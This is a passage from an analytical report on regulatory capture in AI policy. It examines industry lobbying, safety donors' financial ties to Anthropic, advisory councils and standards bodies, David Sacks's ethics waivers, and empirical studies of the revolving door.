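The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the final AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately and then agreed on its labels.

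The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, in 89 of the 100 articles. Epistemic and discourse influence was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law, which often involved copyright, privacy, antitrust or labour rules. Reuters articles from the first two periods contained about two mechanisms each, and those from early 2025 about three. Forty-nine articles also contained a narrative used to justify the influence. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), then complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12). Governments that adopted the industry's framing most often talked about competitiveness.

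These numbers do not measure how far companies have captured AI policy. The team chose articles about AI regulation, mostly from times when people were fighting over it, so influence was likely to appear in nearly all of them. The choice of articles also made a large difference to the results, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Journalists can't report meetings they never hear about, so even the 3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much lobbying took place.

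Choosing the labels required a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Some labels also cover conduct that is not capture as defined in this report. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law. A minister who says that regulation harms competitiveness may be repeating a lobbyist's line or may believe it.

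Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. That fits awkwardly with their conclusion that policymakers should treat corporate capture as an emergency. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators, who could take one decision, such as the delay of the high-risk duties, and look for evidence that each mechanism contributed to it.

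### The companies' case

AI companies and their allies argue that much of what critics call capture is ordinary and necessary advice. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that governments often know too little about AI to ask the right questions. Rules written without the industry might not work, and some could cause harm. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group linked to a pro-AI super PAC, called keeping developers at arm's length a "dangerous fantasy". Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, agreed that officials should collect information from companies, but said companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

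Some of the rules have been badly drafted. The amendment that OpenAI opposed in 2022 could have classified a tool for writing birthday messages as high-risk because its output looked human. Legislators can also write a sound rule too early. Dickinson argues that laws made for one technology go out of date, and that general laws on fraud, contracts and negligence already cover much of the harm AI can do. He expects large companies to shape any new AI statute for their own benefit, and this risk of capture is part of his case for doing less. But a negligence suit usually comes after someone has been hurt, which is of little help if the feared harm is a catastrophe.

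Companies can also fairly complain about the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules. If each state's paperwork cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million, which would burden a small developer far more than OpenAI. The complaint is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which largely spare small developers and closely resemble each other.

Finally, a company that persuades lawmakers has not necessarily captured them. If OpenAI was right that regulators should look at how people use a general-purpose model, the public benefited when lawmakers agreed, even though OpenAI also benefited. It helps to ask who else found the argument convincing. Opponents of SB 1047 included academics with no obvious stake in the outcome, and unfinished standards were a problem for regulators as well as companies. The proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years and put nothing in their place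 persuaded far fewer people outside the industry, and only one senator voted for it.

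## Can safety advocates and their funders capture AI policy?

Safety advocates, meaning the researchers, campaign groups and funders who press for rules against severe harm from AI, also lobby governments. Whether they could capture AI policy depends partly on the definition of capture. Wei and colleagues count only industry influence, so by their definition an advocacy group cannot capture a policy unless it is helping an industry do so. Carpenter and Moss also allow for capture by activists.

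Under the narrow definition, an accuser has to connect the advocates to a company, which is why many recent accusations concern donors who invested in Anthropic. Under the wide one, a campaigner with no investments could capture a regulator by persuading it to adopt rules that cost the public more than they are worth. But the accuser then has to show what the rules are worth. Experts disagree enormously about that, and it depends on how much the rules reduce the probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and makes a $10 trillion disaster less likely. If it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 100, it is worth $100 billion a year and could be a bargain. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, it is worth $100 million a year and could be a case of strong capture.

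Rich donors can also get around Olson's free-rider problem. Few of the millions of people who would gain from a lower risk of disaster will pay for a campaign, but a billionaire can pay for all of it. The campaign could represent a neglected public interest, or it could replace the public's judgement with that of a donor whom voters cannot remove for being wrong.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico set out the charge in detail in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money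 and has long worried about AI.

Open Philanthropy funded fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. The three senators who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

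American law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest, and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This overstated the evidence, because a foundation, Open Philanthropy, was paying the fellows, not a company. But the foundation had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

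In a Fortune newsletter a few days later, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". But Horizon listed its fellows' placements on its own website. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversaw the congressional ethics office, made the more careful complaint that paying people through Horizon seemed to mask the ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

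Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document stating that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", which only partly supports his account, since it also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The senators' offices said elected members made the decisions. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

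Two later reports broadened the accusation. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a critic who called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon to the debate over limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Effective altruists tend to favour such limits, but so do national security hawks worried about China's army, so it is hard to attribute the policy to a few fellows.

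The "lopsided" remark applied only to fellows. Companies have many other routes to officials, such as the private meetings they dominated in Brussels. Zwetsloot argued that government offices need their own experts, partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. He hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

### RAND, the White House and Britain

RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. Its president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. That September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. RAND described him as a "financially disinterested trustee". He left the trust in December.

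That same April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND attributed the secrecy to the draft being unfinished, and said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. But a funder that chose researchers who already agreed with it would not need to influence their conclusions.

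President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included requirements for developers to tell the government about the training and safety testing of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft these requirements. That is closer to writing policy than anything Politico had found about the fellows.

In its October article, Politico made the broader claim that researchers connected to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The British government took up their concerns. It held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up the body that became the AI Security Institute, but neither step produced a binding rule on any company.

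### Donors who were also investors

In 2026, the accusers turned to the donors' shares in Anthropic. In a widely read post on X that September, Bass (2026) described a "regulatory capture machine" that runs in a loop. In this account, as Anthropic's value rises, Moskovitz's foundation grows richer and gives more to safety groups and to journalism about AI risk. The public becomes more frightened and demands regulation, which benefits Anthropic and raises its value again. Bass added that evaluators such as METR, which the same foundation helps to fund, need the company to survive.

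The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced similar connections behind an open letter on the pace of AI development, which 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. It connected the two nonprofits that gave organisational support, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, to effective altruism through their staff's earlier jobs, political donations and funders. These links make coordination possible, but people who share a worry about AI might also take similar jobs and sign the same letter without coordinating.

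Several of the financial claims are wrong or misleading. The Townhall column that Claude largely drafted says Moskovitz led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round and that Moskovitz was one of several other participants.

The column also says that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement to regulate it. The largest outside owners are Amazon, with 14.6 per cent, and Google, with 13.4 per cent, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, an account of the company's November 2026 stock-market listing. Forbes puts Tallinn's share at 1.15 per cent, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, and the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away at no more than 0.8 per cent.

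Bass wrote that this stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, but Forbes India's *Change agents* dates the first estimate to mid-November 2025. The larger figure appears to come from multiplying the 0.8 per cent by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation of May 2026, so it is an upper limit. If Forbes based its $500 million estimate on the company's $183 billion valuation of September 2025, the stake was then about 0.27 per cent of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $2.6 billion in May 2026. The stake certainly grew, but Bass compared a mid-range estimate with an upper limit.

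Larger totals need similar care. Townhall's column gives no source for its claim that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". Forbes India put giving by Moskovitz and his wife to all causes at more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. The campaign group Bull Moose Project's report *The $43 Billion Machine* says the donors behind the network have publicly committed another $37.8 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives the same figure for the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders, who have promised 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, but not to AI groups. The company's filing describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

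### What the donors say, and what they did

In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. He and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, before the shares rose greatly in value. Tuna told Forbes that one purpose of the move was to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". After Bass's post, Moskovitz wrote that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

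It is still unclear which organisation holds the shares. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, does not name Anthropic, although it groups private investments into general categories. The head of Coefficient Giving said the shares had not gone to his organisation. A spokesman for the couple declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Naming it would do them little harm and would make the rest of their account easier to check.

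After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot get richer by selling the shares. Some conflict remains, because their foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the groups it supports know this. But the groups do not depend on Anthropic's survival, contrary to Bass's claim. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in late 2025, and Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. Even if the Anthropic shares were worth $7.7 billion and all belonged to Good Ventures, they would make up a little over 40 per cent of its portfolio, less than the majority Bass described.

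Tallinn has a more direct interest, since he still owns his Anthropic shares. He invested about $60 million, and his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the price of the November listing. That is roughly three-quarters of Forbes's estimate of his fortune, so groups that rely on him have more reason to worry about Anthropic's share price. A waiting period after the listing prevents him from selling yet. Friends say he hopes to give proceeds from his AI investments to safety nonprofits, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*.

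Jaan Tallinn publishes a list of his donations, which puts his support for AI safety at about $170 million. The money did not have to come from Anthropic. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* explains that his 2024 commitment was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. This came to $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

This giving could have been a business investment, though Tallinn's policy demands fit that explanation badly. If the giving had raised Anthropic's value by only 1.1 per cent, the gain on his shares would have covered all $170 million. But in 2023 he said governments should limit the computing power that developers may use to train new models. If such a limit reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, he would lose about $3 billion.

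He also told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care," but that the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and he doubted that anyone should be building such systems. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

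The donors' views have often differed from Anthropic's. In June 2023, while researchers funded by Open Philanthropy were recommending licences, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked "like picking winners". By late 2026 the donors and the company were closer, since Amodei was also asking for mandatory rules and a slower pace. Townhall's column also reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors about a public backlash against AI. Such warnings are routine, but they count somewhat against the idea that fear of AI is good for the company.

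### Could the money capture the advocates?

Anthropic's wealth may change the safety movement more than it changes the law. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of safety funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. A campaign group that expects donations from Anthropic's founders and staff has a reason to prefer rules that Anthropic would accept. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with the companies.

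Personal ties could have the same effect without any money, as in Kwak's account of cultural capture. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI laboratory combined. A grant-maker whose friends work at one company may judge that company more kindly than others, and neither side may notice.

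Disclosure helps outsiders judge such ties, and the movement's record on it is mixed. Transformer tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Transformer also found that Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, and criticised the group for doing so.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

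Some critics of the safety movement want stricter regulation of AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on human extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once, and asked how to use that one chance.

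If the critics are right, safety advocates could cause corrosive capture even while asking for tougher laws. Companies would escape rules on the products they already sell because Congress was busy with dangers that might never arrive. Raji also feared entry-barrier capture, since only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. Both kinds of capture could occur together if Congress required a licence that the largest companies could afford but imposed no new duties on privacy or discrimination.

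RAND's spokesman responded that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other problems at the same time. The EU's AI Act covers both, and Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, carried by Boston 25 News, the Associated Press reported that even narrow attempts in Congress to regulate technology have failed over the years, and that a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

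This makes it unlikely that warnings of extinction are the main reason for the lack of federal rules on present harms. The warnings may still have taken up hearings and staff time that would have gone to another subject. One test would be to look for a bill on bias or privacy that had enough support before 2023 and lost it when its backers turned to catastrophic risk. Neither Raji nor Venkatasubramanian named such a bill in the article.

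### Which policy moved?

The licensing plans of 2023 fail Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture because Congress never enacted them. Comparing the two texts could help show whether Alstott influenced Blumenthal's proposal, but a match would only show influence over a plan that never became law.

Biden's reporting requirements come closer to capture, because policy did change and RAND staff reportedly helped write the order. But the order only asked a few large developers for information and kept nobody out of the market, so it is difficult to say how the public lost. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which suggests that the advocates' influence over the White House ended with the administration that had welcomed them.

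The safety movement's clearest success is probably SB 53 in California, where outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Tallinn's giving, so one can trace a path from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, to a law that Anthropic supported. That path is public, and the advocates did not get everything they wanted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 requires much less of developers. A critic could argue that its paperwork is useless, but it would be much harder to show that the law does more harm than good, especially since it largely spares small companies.

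The 2026 campaign in Washington has produced proposals but no general law on frontier developers. Reuters reported in August (*US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*) that AI safety bills had not moved forward and that Trump had accused the lawmakers behind them of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". Senator Sanders announced his own bill in September, the same week that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the technology. Bass and Townhall's column treat Coxon as part of the campaign for capture. Yet Sanders's bill would pause all advanced AI development, including Anthropic's, until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

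The donors and advocates have written and spoken about their intentions for years, so their intentions are better documented than those of most companies. Most say they fear a disaster, and several have asked for rules that would cost them money. Carpenter and Moss's test of intent would therefore probably clear them of capture, even if they are mistaken, but a definition based only on influence and results would not.

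Better evidence than a chart of grants and marriages might include a message in which a donor asked a group to support a clause because it would hurt Anthropic's rivals, or a record of a group dropping a demand after a funder with Anthropic shares objected. It would also need to include a law or official decision that followed, and a reasoned account of who was worse off.

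## How do advice, expertise and staff carry influence?

Few officials have trained a large AI model, and most of the people who have done so work for companies that officials might want to regulate. Governments therefore get much of their knowledge about AI from lobbyists, advisory councils, standards committees, written comments and people they hire from industry. The people who provide this information can give officials facts they need while also promoting their own interests.

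### Seventeen interviews from early 2024

For their study of capture, Wei and colleagues conducted interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four at European and British think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

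| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
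| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for election campaigns |

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they had little to protect. The other thought entry barriers made no difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think US policy had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

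The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, but they don't measure how often it changed a policy. Wei and colleagues found some of the interviewees through people they knew, and the list may have prompted answers that nobody would have volunteered. Many interviewees also worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, which helped them notice corporate influence but gave them some reason to resent it.

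When the interviews took place, no law on general-purpose AI was being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU. Californian and European duties now apply. Developers also have much more to protect, now that investors value the largest at hundreds of billions of dollars. Since the interviews, the industry has formed large super PACs, and several technology investors have taken jobs in the Trump administration. The low counts for donations and for competition are probably the most out-of-date findings.

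### Setting the agenda

Companies may be able to influence policy by deciding which questions officials consider, without having to argue about the answers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies urging governments to regulate particular uses of AI, so that the duties fall on the customer rather than the developer. One researcher complained that when police or armies used a language model, its developer would say that this was not its business. Another described companies drawing legislators into technical detail, and compared it to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. But legislators still need the technical detail, because a rule that ignores how models work may fail.

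Companies also set the agenda by acting first, as they did with the voluntary safety frameworks that SB 53 later made compulsory. A favourable interpretation is that legislators adopted a practice that had been shown to work, while a critical one is that the companies had shaped legislators' idea of what a safety law should look like. SB 1047 is some evidence against the critical interpretation, because California's legislature passed that stricter bill when the voluntary frameworks already existed.

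One interviewee thought "industry consensus" was by far the biggest channel of influence. Trade associations can create an impression of consensus, although their largest members may have the most say in what an association asks for. An official who hears the same request from four associations may be hearing from the same few companies.

Influence can reach officials through universities and newspapers. Academics who study large models often need a company's computing power, which gives them a reason to choose questions useful to the company. Birhane and colleagues add that some researchers draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, and that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms.

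An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics who already agree with them, for instance by endowing a professorship. This funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because it gives those academics more time and a larger audience than colleagues who disagree. Checking whether researchers changed their views after being funded would therefore miss much of the influence.

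Many interviewees also thought that companies influence journalists, for example through sponsored articles and jointly hosted events. Most of the published evidence on this is about who gets quoted. Birhane and colleagues cite a finding that representatives of technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in the New York Times' coverage, and civil society 6 per cent. Many AI stories are about a company's product, so one would expect companies to be quoted most. The figures don't measure whether officials who read the articles came to agree with the companies.

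### Who holds the advisory seats

Governments also give some outsiders formal roles on bodies that differ greatly in who may join and what their members can do.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (US) | Mostly technology executives and investors | Make recommendations to the president |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Senior federal officials | Coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups |
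| AI Act advisory forum (EU) | Companies, civil society groups and academics | Give opinions to the Commission and member governments |
| AI Act scientific panel (EU) | Experts who must be independent of AI providers | Advise the AI Office and alert it to serious risks |
| Joint Technical Committee 21 (Europe) | Delegates from national standards bodies, many of them company employees | Write technical standards for the AI Act |

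President Trump appointed the first 13 members of the American council in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (2026). The physicist John Martinis is the only current academic. Under President Biden, two-thirds of the council's 30 members belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine, according to Mervis's *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (2026).

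Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left Elon Musk and Sam Altman off the council. Nobody from Anthropic was on the first list either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have asked most loudly for federal rules, therefore had no seat, while Andreessen got one and has accused such companies of seeking regulatory capture. The council can grow to 24 members, so the balance may change.

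A seat on the council carries no power to make rules, but it gives members a chance to influence a policy before it is drafted. That influence is harder for outsiders to trace than a comment on a published draft. Some advisers can have it without a seat. Huang also advises the president on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), and his company sells most of the chips used to train frontier models.

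In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, but Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was an executive at Uber.

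The EU tries to keep independent advice separate from advice from interested parties. Companies may join the AI Act's advisory forum, which must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, but not its scientific panel. The panel's members can warn the AI Office that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the office may respond by demanding documents or testing the model.

European companies have more direct influence over technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, regulators presume it has met the matching requirement of the AI Act. Joint Technical Committee 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up, is writing these standards for high-risk systems. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The work takes years and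 is mostly unpaid, so a large company can spare an engineer for it more easily than a charity can. Some civil society groups can comment on drafts but have no vote.

Companies face some limits on what they can do with their majority. National bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission can refuse to approve a standard or write its own specifications. Engineers from rival companies may also disagree. Only one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected companies of deliberately slowing the work.

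The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to lead the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, which suggests that access did not get every company what it wanted.

Britain has relied more on individual advisers. In January 2025 the government published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by Matt Clifford, who co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups, and accepted all 50 of his recommendations at least in part. The plan was mainly about promoting AI, through data centres, public computing power and training. The acceptance rate may overstate Clifford's influence, because the government had asked for the plan because it already wanted growth.

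### David Sacks and his investments

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, has also been accused of a conflict of interest. He was a partner in the investment firm Craft Ventures when Trump chose him in December 2024 as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a "special government employee", a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) says that such employees have looser ethics rules because their work is meant to be temporary, and that private employers can pay them for time spent on government business.

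American criminal law prohibits officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency, which covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted by The Lever). By then, Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In June, Axios (2025) reported that, according to a White House memo, he was also selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

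Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) found that Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

A decision of "general applicability" affects a whole industry rather than one named company. Such a decision can be worth more to someone with many investments than a decision about a single company, even though it may sound safer. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of 400 companies. A government contract that makes one of them 20 per cent more valuable earns the investor $200,000, while a change in the law that makes all of them 1 per cent more valuable earns $4 million.

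Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked the objective analysis such a decision needs. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

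His first point applies to the investments he sold, but not to the ones he kept. His second would be more convincing if outsiders could check it. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, his financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody could verify the facts in the cryptocurrency waiver. Trump had also dismissed the ethics office's director a month before that waiver.

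The policy most often linked to Sacks is the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Sacks, an adviser with AI investments, had proposed the idea several times before Trump agreed to it, and OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. This is good evidence that he influenced the order, but it doesn't show that his investments affected his advice, because he could have held the same opinion without them. A better test would be a decision in which his stated principles conflicted with his financial interests. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the policy, told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was Sacks's judgment.

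Sacks's time as a special government employee ended in March 2026, and he became co-chair of the president's science council (The Straits Times, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*). He still advises the president on AI. In September he told CBS News that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

The British government handled a similar appointment differently in 2023, when it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Requiring such sales may deter some well-qualified investors, but it leaves much less room for later disputes about conflicts of interest.

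### From 90 days to 30

An executive order signed in June 2026 came closer to what some industry officials wanted than an earlier draft had. Under the order, developers give the government access to certain advanced models before other trusted partners receive them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed text with a May draft that the White House rejected. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, some industry officials had wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30.

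The companies had asked for a cut of 76 days and got 60, almost four-fifths of it. Both the request and a change of text in the same direction are on record here, which is unusual. But BGR does not name the officials or describe their meetings, and the White House may have had its own reasons. Trump has long argued that delay would help China, and early access was supposed to help trusted partners protect critical infrastructure, which is a public benefit.

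The shorter period hurts the public only if a good test takes longer. If government testers need 25 days, the public loses nothing and the partners can start sooner, but if they need 60, they will have to release a judgement with the test half done. An accusation of capture would need evidence of how long a good test takes, as well as of the lobbying.

### What companies put in writing

Public comments are easier to study than private advice because agencies publish them. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments to federal agencies about AI and analysed the 2,664 that remained after they removed short comments, form letters and duplicates. They used language models to find and classify the sources each comment cited.

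In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

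Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of all the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations, so businesses were not especially prone to heavy self-citation. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64 per cent of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

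These numbers don't measure influence, since a short comment from a company that an agency depends on could matter more than a well-referenced one from a university. They are also compatible with information capture that doesn't involve citations. A company that withholds its internal test results will cite little, but so will a company that has nothing to hide and writes carelessly. Information management came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, mostly as withholding, while flooding officials with material came up in one.

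### Favours or skill?

The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the organisations with a stake in its policies, could influence officials long before they change jobs. Economists have proposed two opposite effects. Officials who hope to work for a company may do it favours, which weakens regulation. But companies also want to hire people who know the rules well and can handle difficult cases, so ambitious officials may try to impress them by being strict and competent, which strengthens regulation.

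In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested for favours using decisions by American patent examiners. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications for inventors. An application goes to an examiner who handles that kind of technology, and the filing firm has little control over which one. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare how different examiners treated the same firm, and how the same examiner treated different firms.

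Patent examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Other scientists and inventors cited these patents less than usual, which suggests that they were of lower quality and that the firms had not simply filed better applications. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, such as those in places where they probably wanted to live. A wish to display skill would not explain this leniency, so the results favour the explanation that examiners went easier on firms they hoped would hire them.

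By contrast, a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms tended to have been tougher in enforcement, as one would expect if they were advertising their ability. The study followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It also found some evidence of favours among lawyers based in Washington.

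The difference may come from what future employers want and what they can see. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications, and few people notice one weak patent. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who is formidable in court, which a lawyer can show publicly at trial. If so, favours should be more common in quiet, routine decisions than in prominent ones.

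Former officials can also sell their connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress. If clients were paying for access to that member, the lobbyist's income should fall when the member left office. It should change little if clients were paying for knowledge of policy or procedure, which the lobbyist would still have.

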